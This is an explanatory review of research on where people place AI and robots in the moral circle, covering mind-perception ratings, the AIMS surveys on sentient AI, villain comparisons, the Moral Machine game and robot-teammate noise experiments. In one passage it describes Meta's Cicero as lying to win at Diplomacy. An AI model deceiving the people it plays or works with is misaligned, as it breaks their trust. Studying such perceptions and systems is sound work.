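The robot Kismet scored close to the dead woman on experience. Respondents attributed neither experience nor agency to her, according to the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind* (2007). On agency, however, Kismet ranked between the young chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl. God also scored high on agency and low on experience, which includes the capacity to feel hunger.

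One weakness of the 2007 evidence is that its 2,399 completed surveys came from volunteers who followed links from psychology websites, and one person could complete several. Another is that the factor analysis used only thirteen characters, so a different set might have produced different dimensions. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argue that it was premature to conclude that people divide mental life into two parts. The two dimensions may only describe how people see differences between such characters. This matters less for the ratings of AI, because Ladak and colleagues asked directly about pain and pleasure, and their own factor analysis supported treating the four qualities separately.

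Across these studies, people have consistently rated machines low on experience, but machines' rank on agency has varied. Kismet outranked a young chimpanzee in 2007. In a 2022 study of eight real systems, including Roomba, Siri and Sophia, people rated each one lower on agency than a frog. In the 2025 ratings, every AI scored below the ant, and the highest, Cicero, at 39.42, did not differ significantly from a chicken or a toddler. The toddler's low score probably reflects the question about self-control. Kismet may have ranked high partly because the 2007 agency dimension also covered communication and recognising emotions, which the robot's description highlighted.

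The finding that people see ChatGPT as no more capable of feeling than a rock can be true alongside surveys that appear to contradict it. The University of Waterloo describes research by Clara Colombatto as showing that most of the general public already sees AI consciousness as a reality. If most people rated ChatGPT's consciousness at 5 out of 100, they would be attributing some consciousness to it, but the average could still be near the bottom of the scale. The questions also differ, since a person might think that ChatGPT is aware of something without thinking that it can suffer. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* asked about imagined AI that nobody could tell from a human, and found that people rated its consciousness about level with an ant's on average.

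### As responsible as a chimpanzee

Machines scored much higher on moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong. The table shows the lowest and highest scores for each of the four qualities.

| Quality | Lowest entity | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral patiency | Rock, 11.74 | Roomba, 18.41 | Jennie, 35.92 | 95.39 |
| Perceived experience | Plate, 3.64 | Roomba, 4.86 | Jennie, 16.87 | 96.93 |
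| Moral agency | Plate, 9.33 | Roomba, 23.20 | Self-driving car, 54.58 | 94.28 |
| Perceived agency | Rock, 4.01 | Jennie, 21.85 | Cicero, 39.42 | 93.72 |

The self-driving car's moral agency did not differ significantly from the chimpanzee's, which was the highest of any animal. Wysa, Sophia and Replika scored higher than every animal except the chimpanzee. ChatGPT was level with the cat, AlphaZero with the chicken and Roomba with the crab. Only the corporation and the adult human scored far above all fourteen AIs.

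One of the two questions asks how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person. In answering it, participants apparently considered, at least to some extent, whether the entity could be at fault, and not only how much they disliked the thought of an injury, such as a car running somebody over. A falling rock can also kill, but the rock scored far below all but one of the AIs.

Ladak and colleagues offer several explanations, none of which they tested. Some systems may score higher because of the damage they could do, since a self-driving car can cause fatal accidents and a companion or mental-health chatbot can harm a vulnerable user. When nobody can predict exactly what a system will decide, it may also be unclear which human is to blame, so people may blame whatever was closest to the harm. People may also dislike machines making moral decisions, and judge them more strictly when they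 do.

Cicero's ratings support the explanation based on possible damage. Meta built Cicero to play the strategy game Diplomacy, and its description mentions negotiation and deception. Participants gave it the most perceived agency of any AI, but they rated its moral agency higher than only Roomba's and AlphaZero's. Cicero lies to win and may plan well, but its actions have little effect outside the game.

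### Why the scores come apart

An entity can score low on one scale and in the middle of another because moral patiency concerns harm done to the entity, while moral agency concerns harm it does. For example, a car that feels nothing can still kill somebody. Participants rated the corporation very high in moral agency and moderate in moral patiency, and attributed little experience to it.

Ladak and colleagues tested how well perceived mind explains the moral scores of the 14 AIs. In their model, each extra point of perceived experience is associated with 0.43 more points of moral patiency, and each extra point of perceived agency with 0.20 more. For moral agency, the figures are almost equal, at 0.26 for experience and 0.28 for agency. Perceived experience, which has the strongest link to moral patiency, is also the quality people think machines lack.

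Perceived mind explains only 18% of the variance in the AIs' moral patiency and 11% in their moral agency. The model predicts that an AI with no perceived mind would score about 17 on moral patiency and about 32 on moral agency. This difference explains much of why even the less impressive machines score higher on moral agency than on moral patiency.

A further model added the twelve other entities and predicted lower moral patiency for an AI than for a non-AI entity with the same perceived mind. If both score 30 for perceived agency and 10 for perceived experience, the predicted moral patiency is about 27 for the AI and 41 for the other entity. This gap isn't necessarily due to the prejudice called substratism, because the comparison group includes the river and the corporation, which people value for reasons other than their minds. With only twelve such entities, a few unusual ones can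 shift the estimate a good deal. Replacing the river and the corporation with two more plates would probably shrink the gap.

People who said they encountered AI more often, by using it or through stories and news, also rated AIs somewhat higher on moral patiency, even after the researchers controlled for perceived mind. Each step up a six-point frequency scale was associated with a rating 1.84 points higher, or about 9 points between "Never" and "Daily". This exploratory result can't show whether contact with AI makes people care about it or whether people who care about AI seek it out.

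A smaller study, *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, 2025), found a similar split using a different method. The researchers told 156 American adults about someone who pushed Drew to the ground or called Drew a mean name. Drew was a boy, a robot or a toy bear, depending on the group. Participants then rated Drew's mental capacities and how much the act hurt Drew, on scales from 0 to 3.

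| | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived agency | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Perceived experience | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| How much the act hurt Drew | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Participants rated the robot's agency much closer to the boy's than to the bear's, but thought the act hurt the robot no more than it hurt the bear. Ratings of hurt depended strongly on perceived experience and not detectably on perceived agency. Yet participants thought the attacker deserved about half a point more punishment for harming the robot than for harming the bear, and only a little less than for harming the boy. Reinecke and colleagues therefore found some disapproval that doesn't depend on believing the victim suffers. People may think the attacker has shown bad character or broken something valuable.

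### What the study leaves out

All the participants lived in the United States, and they judged each system from a picture and two sentences. Many didn't know several of the AIs. Real contact might change the ratings, since people in an earlier study attributed more mind to ChatGPT after reading three short prompts and its replies. The researchers measured each quality with only two questions. The ratings also don't show which features caused the differences between AIs, because systems such as Jennie and Roomba differ in appearance, purpose and description. The ratings apply to particular products as the public knew them before the paper appeared in April 2025, and the same names may now refer to more capable systems.

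The study also can't show whether people rank machines above or below humans they revile. The only people it includes are "adult human" and "toddler", both described as typical members of the species. It has no murderer, terrorist or other villain, and no outgroup such as foreigners, refugees or members of a rival political party.

The earlier results can't fill that gap because they measure something different. The murderer's average of 0.71 on the MES short form and Jennie's 35.92 are each roughly a quarter to a third of the maximum, but the first measures how much duty people accept towards a murderer, and the second how wrong they think it is to harm a robot puppy. Someone who feels no duty towards a murderer may still think it very wrong to torture one.

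## Where people place AI that is described as sentient

People who rated existing AI systems thought that none had much capacity to feel, and the less capacity they saw in a system, the less wrong they thought it was to harm it. People may therefore rank machines low because they doubt that machines have experiences. Researchers can test this by telling people that an AI can feel and then asking how much that AI matters morally. The Sentience Institute has done this since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of American adults.

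### One statement about the moral circle

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports the survey's first wave, which 1,232 adults took in November and December 2021. The polling company Ipsos recruited them to match the US census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. The researchers weighted the answers to correct the remaining imbalances, which reduced the survey's precision to that of a sample of 942.

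Participants read a definition of sentience that gave happiness and suffering as examples. "Robots/AIs" had the same broad meaning as in the twelve-entity placement study. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "Sentient robots/AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle" on a six-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or chose "no opinion".

In 2021, 48.25% of participants who had an opinion agreed at least somewhat with the moral circle statement. Across the six statements in this group, an average of 17% of participants had no opinion. If the share was similar for the moral circle statement, about 40% of all participants agreed with it and 43% disagreed.

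Like the old checklist, the statement concerns only the boundary of the moral circle, so the 48% doesn't conflict with the finding that people place robots further out than apple trees.

Support for sentient AIs also varied greatly with the question. According to Pauketat and colleagues, 82% agreed that sentient AIs deserve protection from people who would enjoy hurting them, and 75% that they deserve respect, but only 37% supported giving them legal rights. The questionnaire didn't define "moral circle", and the researchers accept that some participants may have misunderstood it. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, especially one that sounds kind. This would inflate every percentage, but it would affect comparisons between entities less because it would raise agreement for all of them.

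### Below animals and the environment

Later in the questionnaire, the same people responded to two matching statements, "Animals deserve to be included in the moral circle" and "The environment deserves to be included in the moral circle". The statement about sentient AI scored well below both.

Pauketat and colleagues measured the size of the difference with generalised eta squared, which was .240. This means that about a quarter of the variation in answers came from whether people were judging sentient AI, animals or the environment. The rest came from differences between people and from inconsistencies in their answers.

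If animals and the environment had the same average, an effect of .240 would put sentient AI about 1.2 standard deviations below them. That is a large gap, but only an approximate one, because the two averages differed slightly, at least in the 2023 wave. If answers followed a bell curve, close to nine in ten people would score animals higher than the average score for sentient AI.

The researchers also compared the three on whether their welfare "is one of the most important social issues in the world today". The effect was larger, at .335, or about 1.5 standard deviations on the same assumption. The larger gap may come partly from the wording, because the statement about machines refers to "the welfare of robots/AIs" without the word "sentient", while people generally accept that animals can suffer. People may also think that sentient AI would matter a great deal if it existed, but that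 its welfare isn't a pressing issue today.

The order of the questions could have affected both comparisons. Everyone answered the questions about AI before those about animals and the environment, so some participants may have rated animals higher by contrast with the robots they had just rated. This could have widened the gap, but it is unlikely to have created one this large.

Mendelová's (2023) master's thesis, *Humans, artificial intelligence and sentience*, supports the broad order. She reanalysed the 2021 data and found that most participants would include animals in the moral circle and consider their welfare an important issue. She writes that only a small share would include sentient AI, but this understates the support, since nearly half of the people with an opinion agreed.

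According to *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, a study of public support for legal protection, law professors also seem to favor general legal protection less for sentient AI than for other neglected groups, such as animals or the environment.

People who gave more consideration to animals and the environment also tended to give more to sentient AI. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that concern may spill over from one kind of nonhuman to another, and note that vegans showed more concern for AI than others did, even after controlling for other characteristics. The result for vegans is tentative because it may rest on very few people. Vegans made up 0.5% of the comparable sample in 2024, and the same share of the 2021 sample would have been about six people.

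### From digital brains to video game characters

Participants also rated how much moral concern they ought to show for each of eleven kinds of AI, from 1 ("less concern") to 5 ("more concern"). *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) gives the averages for the second wave, from 2023.

| Kind of AI | Mean concern, 2023 (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Exact digital copies of human brains | 3.43 |
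| Human-like companion robots | 3.34 |
| Human-like retail robots | 3.11 |
| Animal-like companion robots | 3.10 |
| Exact digital copies of animals | 3.07 |
| AI personal assistants | 3.02 |
| Complex language algorithms | 2.90 |
| Machine-like factory production robots | 2.78 |
| Machine-like cleaning robots | 2.66 |
| Virtual avatars | 2.63 |
| AI video game characters | 2.46 |

Most adjacent entries in this list differ by a statistically significant amount, but human-like retail robots, animal-like companion robots and digital copies of animals are effectively tied, as are cleaning robots and virtual avatars.

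Resemblance to a person or an animal seems to matter most. The top five are all copies or imitations of living things, while the robots described to participants as "machine-like" come near the bottom. Digital copies rank in the same order as their originals, with the human brain above the animal. Yet a companion robot that merely resembles a human scored only 0.09 lower than an exact copy of a human brain, although the case that the copy can feel is much stronger.

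Video game characters don't fit this explanation, since many of them look and talk like people. They may score low because players are used to killing them, or because their suffering is plainly part of a story. The question gave only the names of the eleven kinds, so participants may have imagined very different things.

Pauketat and colleagues report that moral concern for a kind of AI tended to rise overall with how connected people thought it was to humans, though not in every case. In another question, participants rated this connection by choosing between pictures of pairs of circles. Personal assistants scored 3.74 and digital copies of animals 3.08 in 2021, yet the two received nearly the same moral concern in 2023.

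The scale is hard to interpret because the question has no stated baseline for "less" or "more". An average of 3.43 for a digital brain could mean more concern than for other machines, or more than participants show it now. It doesn't mean that people value a digital brain about two-thirds as much as a person.

We can't tell from the AIMS data whether kinds of AI differ from each other more than AI differs from some living things, because participants rated the eleven kinds of AI on a different scale from animals and the environment, and nobody rated a particular animal or plant. If the differences among kinds of AI are larger, people might rank a digital brain above a fish but a cleaning robot far below it.

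The gaps can still be roughly compared in standard deviations. The 0.97-point gap between digital brains and video game characters is about 0.8 standard deviations, smaller than the gap of about 1.2 between sentient AI and either animals or the environment. In both waves, the kind of AI explained only about 5% of the variation in concern, while the difference between sentient AI, animals and the environment explained about a quarter.

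Ratings differ less among machines than between machines and animals in general. The differences among machines could still be larger than the gap between a machine and a low-ranking animal or plant, though in the ratings of existing systems even the highest-scoring AI, a robot puppy, ranked below an ant.

### Three waves, little change

In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) repeated the survey with 1,169 new participants in April and May 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Public attention to AI had grown a lot, but only nine of the 93 answers compared changed by a statistically significant amount. People felt more threatened by AI, saw more mind in it and thought it more likely that sentient AI would exist within 100 years.

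The share of respondents who agreed that sentient AIs deserve a place in the moral circle fell from 48.25% to 44.6%. Chance could produce a fall of this size between two samples, and Anthis and colleagues found no significant change in agreement with any individual statement about moral concern. The share who agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect also fell slightly, from 75% to 71%.

Animals and the environment still ranked above AI. The effect size was .254 for inclusion in the moral circle and .294 for importance as a social issue, close to the 2021 figures. All three differed significantly from one another on both questions.

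Sources differ on whether moral concern rose. The Sentience Institute says perceptions of mind and moral concern "significantly increased" from 2021 to 2023. Anthis and colleagues base this on a significant rise for every one of the eleven kinds of AI except video game characters. But the 2023 report, which uses the same data, lists a significant rise for only one of the eleven, animal-like companion robots.

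The two analyses most likely differ because the rises were so small that the result depended on the statistical method. The average for digital copies of human brains went from 3.33 to 3.43, a change about as large as its margin of error. In either analysis, people may have become slightly more concerned about particular kinds of AI, but they did not become more willing to include sentient AI in the moral circle.

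The small rise does not seem to have continued in the third wave. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 1,099 adults from November and December 2024, alongside a Prolific sample that showed less concern for AI. In the Ipsos sample, concern averaged 2.94 across the eleven kinds, compared with 2.95 the year before.

On average, people rated the mental capacities of current AI (thinking analytically, being rational, having feelings and experiencing emotions) at about 45.5 out of 100 in 2021, 48.6 in 2023 and 45.6 in 2024. The 2024 averages are unweighted, unlike the earlier ones, so differences of about a point mean little.

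The researchers average six statements into an index of concern for the treatment of sentient AI. One is the moral circle statement, and the others cover torture, physical damage, reprogramming, respect and the importance of AI welfare. In 2024, the index was 3.98 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

A neutral average can hide disagreement, and Mendelová's thesis gives some idea of how much people disagreed in 2021. She used latent class analysis, which groups people by similar patterns of answers, and found three groups of comparable size. The oldest group was the most divided, with some members strongly supporting protection for AI and others strongly opposing it. The youngest group generally supported AI welfare but preferred passive forms of support. The third group, which had the most contact with AI through work and media, also supported AI welfare but was unsure whether some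 harmful acts towards AI were wrong.

The clearest trend is rising support for a global ban on developing sentience in AI, from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. The survey gives little reason to think that people usually support a ban to spare future machines from suffering, since caution about AI development was unrelated to moral consideration of sentient AI in 2021.

### What the word "sentient" changes

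All these results are about AI that people were told to imagine as sentient. For *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) tested the effect of the word "sentient" by giving several of the same statements without it to another 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023. Anthis and colleagues compared the answers with those from the main 2023 survey.

| Statement | Agree, all AIs | Agree, sentient AIs | Difference (95% interval) |
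|---|---|---|---|
| Torturing them is wrong | 60.7% | 76.4% | 15.7 (11.6 to 19.9) |
| They deserve respect | 55.7% | 71.1% | 15.4 (11.1 to 19.7) |
| Campaigns against exploiting them deserve support | 53.0% | 55.8% | 2.8 (−1.8 to 7.3) |
| Physically damaging them without their consent is wrong | 46.2% | 65.1% | 18.9 (14.5 to 23.3) |
| They deserve to be included in the moral circle | 36.2% | 44.6% | 8.4 (4.0 to 12.7) |
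| Re-programming them without their consent is wrong | 29.7% | 45.2% | 15.5 (11.2 to 19.8) |
| They should have legal rights | 26.8% | 37.7% | 10.9 (6.7 to 14.9) |

Describing an AI as sentient had the largest effect on whether people thought it wrong to damage the AI. It had less effect on whether they would include AI in the moral circle, and almost none on whether they would support campaigns against exploitation. People who learn that something can suffer may readily conclude that hurting it is wrong without necessarily granting it a general standing alongside people and animals. Another possibility is that "moral circle" is an unfamiliar phrase, so answers to questions about it depend less on how the AI is described.

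The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, because the supplement also came later and mostly concerned the risks of AI, whereas the main survey had a moral focus. In the supplement, people who saw more risk also tended to show less concern for how AI is treated, so questions about extinction could have lowered the percentages in the "all AIs" column.

Two checks give different results on how much this matters. In one, support for three bans on AI technologies, which both surveys included, was 4.5 to 8 percentage points higher in the supplement. Support for banning sentient AI, for example, was 69.5% in the supplement and 61.5% in the main survey. So the change of survey alone shifted some answers by almost as much as the word "sentient" apparently shifted answers to the moral circle item.

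Agreement with the statement about AI welfare as a major social issue, which never included the word "sentient", was 30.3% in the 2021 main survey and 29.8% in the supplement. The focus on risk therefore doesn't seem to have reduced concern much in general. Differences of 15 points or more, such as those for torture and damage, probably reflect sentience, but part of the 8.4-point difference for the moral circle might not.

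Even if the word "sentient" accounts for all 8.4 points, it doesn't change the order. Assuming opinions follow a bell curve, the rise from 36.2% agreement for AI in general to 44.6% for sentient AI is a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations, which leaves sentient AI about 1.2 standard deviations below animals and the environment. The word would therefore close only about a seventh of the gap between AI in general and these two categories.

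Experiments provide better evidence that describing an AI as sentient changes people's views of it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) varied whether a short text described an AI as sentient, autonomous, both or neither. Describing it as sentient raised moral consideration more than describing it as autonomous did, whereas autonomy made the AI seem more threatening. These experiments compared descriptions of AI only with one another, so they show that moral consideration rose, but not whether it rose enough to move an AI past an animal or a plant.

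In the supplement, participants considered large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. About 68% agreed that "if a large language model develops the capacity to suffer", people must not cause it unnecessary suffering, 57% that its welfare must get more attention, and 50% that people must respect its personhood. Support was again strongest for avoiding harm and weaker for granting a higher status.

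It is unclear how seriously people take the premise that an AI is sentient. In 2023, 24% of participants thought that AI could never be sentient and 38% weren't sure. Only 19% thought that any existing AI was sentient, with 26% of those aged 18 to 35 and 11% of those aged 55 or older thinking so. Someone who thinks a sentient machine is impossible may disagree that it deserves moral standing because the question seems absurd, or agree because they never expect to have to act on it. People's answers might change if they came to believe that a real system could suffer, but we can't tell from the survey in which direction.

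The low rank of sentient AI is also only relative to broad categories. "Animals" probably brings to mind dogs and elephants more than bees, and "the environment" covers everything people depend on to live. In the placement studies, robots were closest to the apple tree and the murderer, and AIMS includes neither. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations is small next to the gap between AI and animals in general, but it could move a robot past the apple tree or the murderer.

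## Whether machines or hated people come last

On the original MES list, Americans put villains last, well below plants. When a later study added robots and AI to a shorter list, participants placed the machines further from the centre of the moral circle than a murderer. If the two scored close together, which one comes last could depend on how researchers summarise the answers.

### One hundred invented raters

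To see how this can happen, suppose 100 people each place a murderer and a robot in the four MES zones, with these results.

| | Murderer | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Inner circle (3 points) | 20 people | 5 people |
| Outer circle (2 points) | 10 people | 10 people |
| Fringes (1 point) | 10 people | 45 people |
| Outside (0 points) | 60 people | 40 people |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Median | 0 | 1 |
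| Share outside | 60% | 40% |

The murderer gets 90 points in total and the robot gets 80, so the robot has the lower mean. The median, which is the middle answer when all 100 are ordered from lowest to highest, is "outside" for the murderer and "fringes" for the robot, so the murderer comes last by median. The murderer also comes last by the share of people who choose "outside".

Which ranking to use depends on the question. The share outside measures how many people think concern for the entity makes no sense. The outer and inner circles together measure how many people accept a duty towards it, and by that count the robot again comes last, with 15 people against 30.

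The mean also depends on how many points each zone is worth. In the example, the murderer has 15 more inner-circle placements than the robot, and the robot has 35 more placements at the fringes. The murderer keeps the higher mean only if an inner-circle placement is worth more than about 2.3 times (35/15) as many points as a placement at the fringes. In the MES, it is worth three times as many. If the zones scored 2, 1.5, 1 and 0 instead, the murderer would average 0.65 and the robot 0.70. The wording of the zones doesn't show which spacing is right.

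A split like this could arise if people disagree more about murderers than about robots. Some people think every human has full moral standing whatever they have done, so they put the murderer in the inner circle with everybody else. Others think a murderer has forfeited all concern. Few people feel that strongly about a robot, so most give it a little concern or none. The standard deviations of 1.22 for the murderer and 0.81 for the robot reflect this difference.

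The raters in the example must also disagree about the order itself. Since 60 people put the murderer outside and only 40 put the robot there, at least 20 must have ranked the robot above the murderer. Since 30 people gave the murderer two points or more and only 15 gave the robot that many, at least 15 must have ranked the murderer higher. With only 100 raters, chance could easily produce the 0.10 gap between the means, but it would rarely produce the 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of raters who put each one outside.

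### What the real averages allow

Published averages limit how closely real answers can match the invented ones. If an entity averages 0.37, the share of its placements that are outside must be between 63% (if all the others are at the fringes) and 88% (if they are all in the inner circle). The same arithmetic gives the limits for the other samples that included villains.

| Sample | Mean | Share outside | Largest possible share in the inner circle |
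|---|---|---|---|
| Three villains, US, 2016 | 0.37 | 63% to 88% | 12% |
| Three villains, US, 2018 | 0.46 | 54% to 85% | 15% |
| Murderer alone, US, 2018 short form | 0.71 | 29% to 76% | 24% |
| Three villains, China, 2026 | 0.18 | 82% to 94% | 6% |

When participants judged murderers, terrorists and child molesters together, they placed them outside the moral circle more than half the time in all three samples, so the median placement was 0. Few participants can have granted them full standing, and very few did in China. The average for the murderer alone could reflect almost anything from most participants granting a little standing to a sharp split between full standing and none.

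The invented murderer, at 0.90, scored higher than any real villain in these samples. A reversal like the one in the example can still occur with a murderer at 0.71, but only if robots average below 0.71.

Two studies give some indirect support to the explanation that some people include every human in their moral circle. In the 2016 study, people who gave more concern to the outgroup also gave more to villains. In the study that added machines, placements of the murderer correlated with those of neighbors and refugees, while placements of the robot did not. The 2016 study excluded participants who scored villains above family or the ingroup, but this rule would have kept anyone who put all humans in the inner circle.

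Neither result shows how many people chose each zone, nor does the article by Pauketat and Anthis, so the published figures neither confirm nor refute the invented pattern. The best evidence would be a table of where people put the robot, broken down by where they put the murderer.

### One hundred moral units and no circle for machines

Raising a robot's rating on the Moral Expansiveness Scale (MES) doesn't lower anyone else's. *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* instead used a fixed total of 100 "moral units". Waytz and colleagues asked 131 Americans on Mechanical Turk to think of their capacity to help, give and show empathy as a currency, and to divide it among the 16 circles. Participants did this twice, once for how they actually divide their concern and once for how a person ideally should, and the two sets of answers did not differ meaningfully.

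The screen shows the circles as rings of increasing size. Nine of them contain only people, starting with immediate family and ending with everyone on all continents. The next ring covers all mammals, and the one after it adds birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. The rings then widen to all animals on earth, down to amoebae, and to animals anywhere in the universe, including aliens. The last three are all living things, all natural things, including rocks, and "all things in existence".

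A robot is neither alive nor natural, so it fits only in the last ring, "all things in existence." The researchers told participants that the categories don't overlap, so units given to this ring don't also go to family or animals. Taken literally, the ring contains only what the other fifteen leave out, which is mostly manufactured things, so a sentient android would be grouped with teaspoons and car parks. Many participants probably didn't reason this way and gave units to the last ring to express care for everything. Either way, the units in that ring don't show how much concern a participant has for machines.

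Villains have no circle of their own either, but the list places them much closer to the center. A murderer falls under "all people in your country", or under immediate family if he is the participant's brother. The circles order beings by social distance and biological kind, and participants have no way to move a person outward for what he has done.

Participants also clicked on the ring that best represented how far their own moral circle extends. Maps of these clicks published by Waytz and colleagues show that people differ a great deal in where they draw the edge. But anyone whose circle reaches the last ring has also included every human. The task therefore cannot record people who would include a robot and exclude a murderer, as at least 20 of the 100 invented raters did.

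Waytz and colleagues used the same order to score the size of a person's moral circle. They multiplied the units a person gave each ring by the ring's number, from 1 for immediate family to 16 for all things in existence, and added the results. Someone who gives all 100 units to immediate family scores 100, and moving 10 of those units to the last ring raises the score to 250. A machine therefore counts as the most distant thing a person can care about because of its place on the list, whatever the participant thinks of it.

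A fixed budget also changes what a zero means. On the MES, a zero means that concern would be nonsensical. In the units task, someone may give everything to family, friends and country, leaving zero for chimpanzees, and still think that torturing a chimpanzee is terrible. With a fixed budget, people who put all humans in the inner circle of the MES would have to choose between a stranger in prison and their own mother. A murderer could therefore get the same zero as a robot that matters little, only because others matter more.

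Waytz and colleagues tested whether the fixed budget had produced the political differences they found. They told another 263 people that they could hand out as many units as they liked. Totals ranged from 10 to 10<sup>53</sup>, so the researchers compared the proportion each person gave to humans. Conservatives still gave humans a larger proportion than liberals did, but the correlation was 0.14, compared with 0.32 under the fixed budget. The second sample was also younger, with an average age of 28 instead of 36, so the budget may not explain the whole drop.

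### Dogs, criminals and cats

Choosing between two victims forces a trade-off more directly. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of an online game in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and somebody has to die. Players see what happens if the car stays on course and what happens if it swerves, then click on the outcome they prefer. The website collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

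The scenarios varied nine factors, including whether the victims were humans or pets, how many there were, how old they were, and whether they were crossing legally. Some scenarios had extra characters, such as doctors, pregnant women and criminals, mostly to make the game less repetitive. Awad and colleagues estimated how much each factor changed a character's probability of being spared. For example, the probability was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

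The researchers also scored each type of character by how much more or less likely players were to spare it, when it appeared alone, than to spare one ordinary adult. A girl scored 0.15 above the adult. By this measure, players were more likely to save dogs than criminals, and least likely to save cats, according to Knight Science Journalism, a program for science journalists at MIT.

The order of dog, criminal and cat is compatible with the strong preference for humans over animals, because that preference comes from comparing ordinary people with pets and excludes criminals. Each character's score comes from a comparison with the ordinary adult, so the order does not mean that players voted directly on a dog against a criminal.

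In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall cites the preference for dogs over criminals as an example of the public recommending unethical actions. Germany's official ethics rules for automated driving, published in 2017, likewise give human life priority over animal life. They also forbid distinctions based on personal features such as age, which would presumably rule out counting a criminal record against someone.

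Villains ranked below chickens, fish and rose bushes in the MES, but criminals fared better in the Moral Machine. "Criminal" covers burglars as well as murderers, which probably explains part of the difference. The questions also differ, since a person who feels no duty to look after a criminal may still be unwilling to kill one to save a cat.

Forced choices also have a drawback, because they hide how strong a preference is. If 90% of players would save a dog over a cat, dogs may matter much more to them, or nearly everyone may have the same slight preference. On the MES, all of these players could put both animals in the same zone.

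The players were also volunteers who had sought out the game or come across it online. Fewer than half a million of the website's more than two million visitors completed its optional demographic survey. Among those who did, age, gender, income, education, religion and politics changed the strength of some preferences but did not reverse any of the nine.

The game never gives players the chance to save a machine, including the self-driving car, so it shows only that some humans can rank below some animals when people have to choose.

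### A robot teammate against a human opponent

Experiments with teams do compare robots with humans. In 2017, Marlena Fraune, Selma Šabanović and Eliot Smith put people into two competing teams, each with two humans and two robots. The robots were less than a foot tall and shaped like an upside-down cup, with a head and two eyes. Participants could blast the other players with noise, and they gave louder blasts to humans on the other team than to robots on their own. Before hearing any noise from other players, they set the volume for their own team at about 80% of the volume for the opponents.

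A later experiment in Fraune's *Our Robots, Our Team* (2020) illustrates the method most clearly. It involved 81 psychology students at New Mexico State University, with an average age of 19. Four students at a time introduced themselves by name, and the experimenter randomly split them into a red and a blue team, each with two students and two robots wearing armbands in the team's color.

For 45 of the students, the robots were Naos, humanoid machines with arms, legs and a face. A Nao would greet them with a sentence such as "Hello, I'm Sam." For the other 36, the robots were iRobot Creates, which have the same round body as a Roomba. These sat on the floor and beeped. Fraune told everyone that the robots heard much as humans do, and that the noise was about as unpleasant for them as for people.

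Each student then went to a separate room and guessed the prices of items such as a couch or a watch. After each of 20 rounds, one member of the winning team assigned each of the eight players, including himself or herself, a different noise level from 80 to 135 decibels, in steps of 5. A chart marked 120 decibels as the threshold of pain.

The game was a simulation in which each student played alone against a computer, won half the rounds and set the noise four times. No student heard more than 100 decibels.

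The students gave softer blasts to teammates than to opponents and, to a much lesser extent, softer blasts to humans than to robots. Partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside the other factors, was 0.589 for team and 0.181 for human or robot. When Fraune compared only robot teammates with human opponents, the robots got the softer noise (partial eta squared 0.235, p < 0.001). She detected no difference in this preference between the talking humanoid, Nao, and the beeping disc. Across both teams together, the noise for humans differed slightly more from the noise for discs than from the noise for Naos (0.052).

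Students had to give each of the eight players a different noise level, so even the gentlest student had to give somebody at least 115 decibels. The result shows whom students hurt when they have to hurt somebody, but it doesn't show that they would hurt a human opponent if they could spare everyone.

Students may also have had a practical reason to protect the robots. The team's answer was the average of its members' guesses, and loud noise might make a teammate guess badly. Students gave their robot teammates softer noise when they found them more useful (correlation −0.33) and when they felt more strongly that they and the robots were one group (−0.26). Fraune found no such correlations for opponents. Loyalty and self-interest could both explain this pattern, even if no one thought that robots have moral standing.

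The finding has held up in repeated experiments. A second experiment by Fraune, Šabanović and Smith, with 102 participants, varied whether humans made up the minority, half or the majority of the participant's team. Participants favored robot teammates over human opponents in all three versions. Collins, Fraune and colleagues (2024), in *Ties That Bind*, ran a similar game in Japan, where students also favored the humans and robots on their own team over the opposing side. All four experiments come from overlapping groups of researchers. They measure behavior with noise blasts in a competitive game, so they provide little evidence about how people treat robots in other settings.

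The opponents were fellow students whom the participants had met a few minutes earlier and who wore armbands of a different color, not people they hated. Someone who treats a robot better than such an opponent wouldn't necessarily rank it above a terrorist. But the experiments do show that a trivial division into teams can outweigh the difference between human and machine, at least for an hour in a laboratory.

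### What people profess and what they do

Fraune also asked the students to rate the other players on scales from 1 to 7, and the ratings put the players in a different order than the noise blasts did.

| Average rating | Human teammates | Robot teammates | Human opponents | Robot opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 6.20 | 5.64 | 5.57 | 5.32 |
| Positive emotions | 4.04 | 3.49 | 3.74 | 3.38 |
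| Feeling part of a group with them | 5.41 | 4.49 | 3.73 | 3.59 |
| Capacity for experience | 5.66 | 3.67 | 5.46 | 3.92 |
| Pain from the noise | 3.53 | 3.68 | 3.25 | 3.73 |

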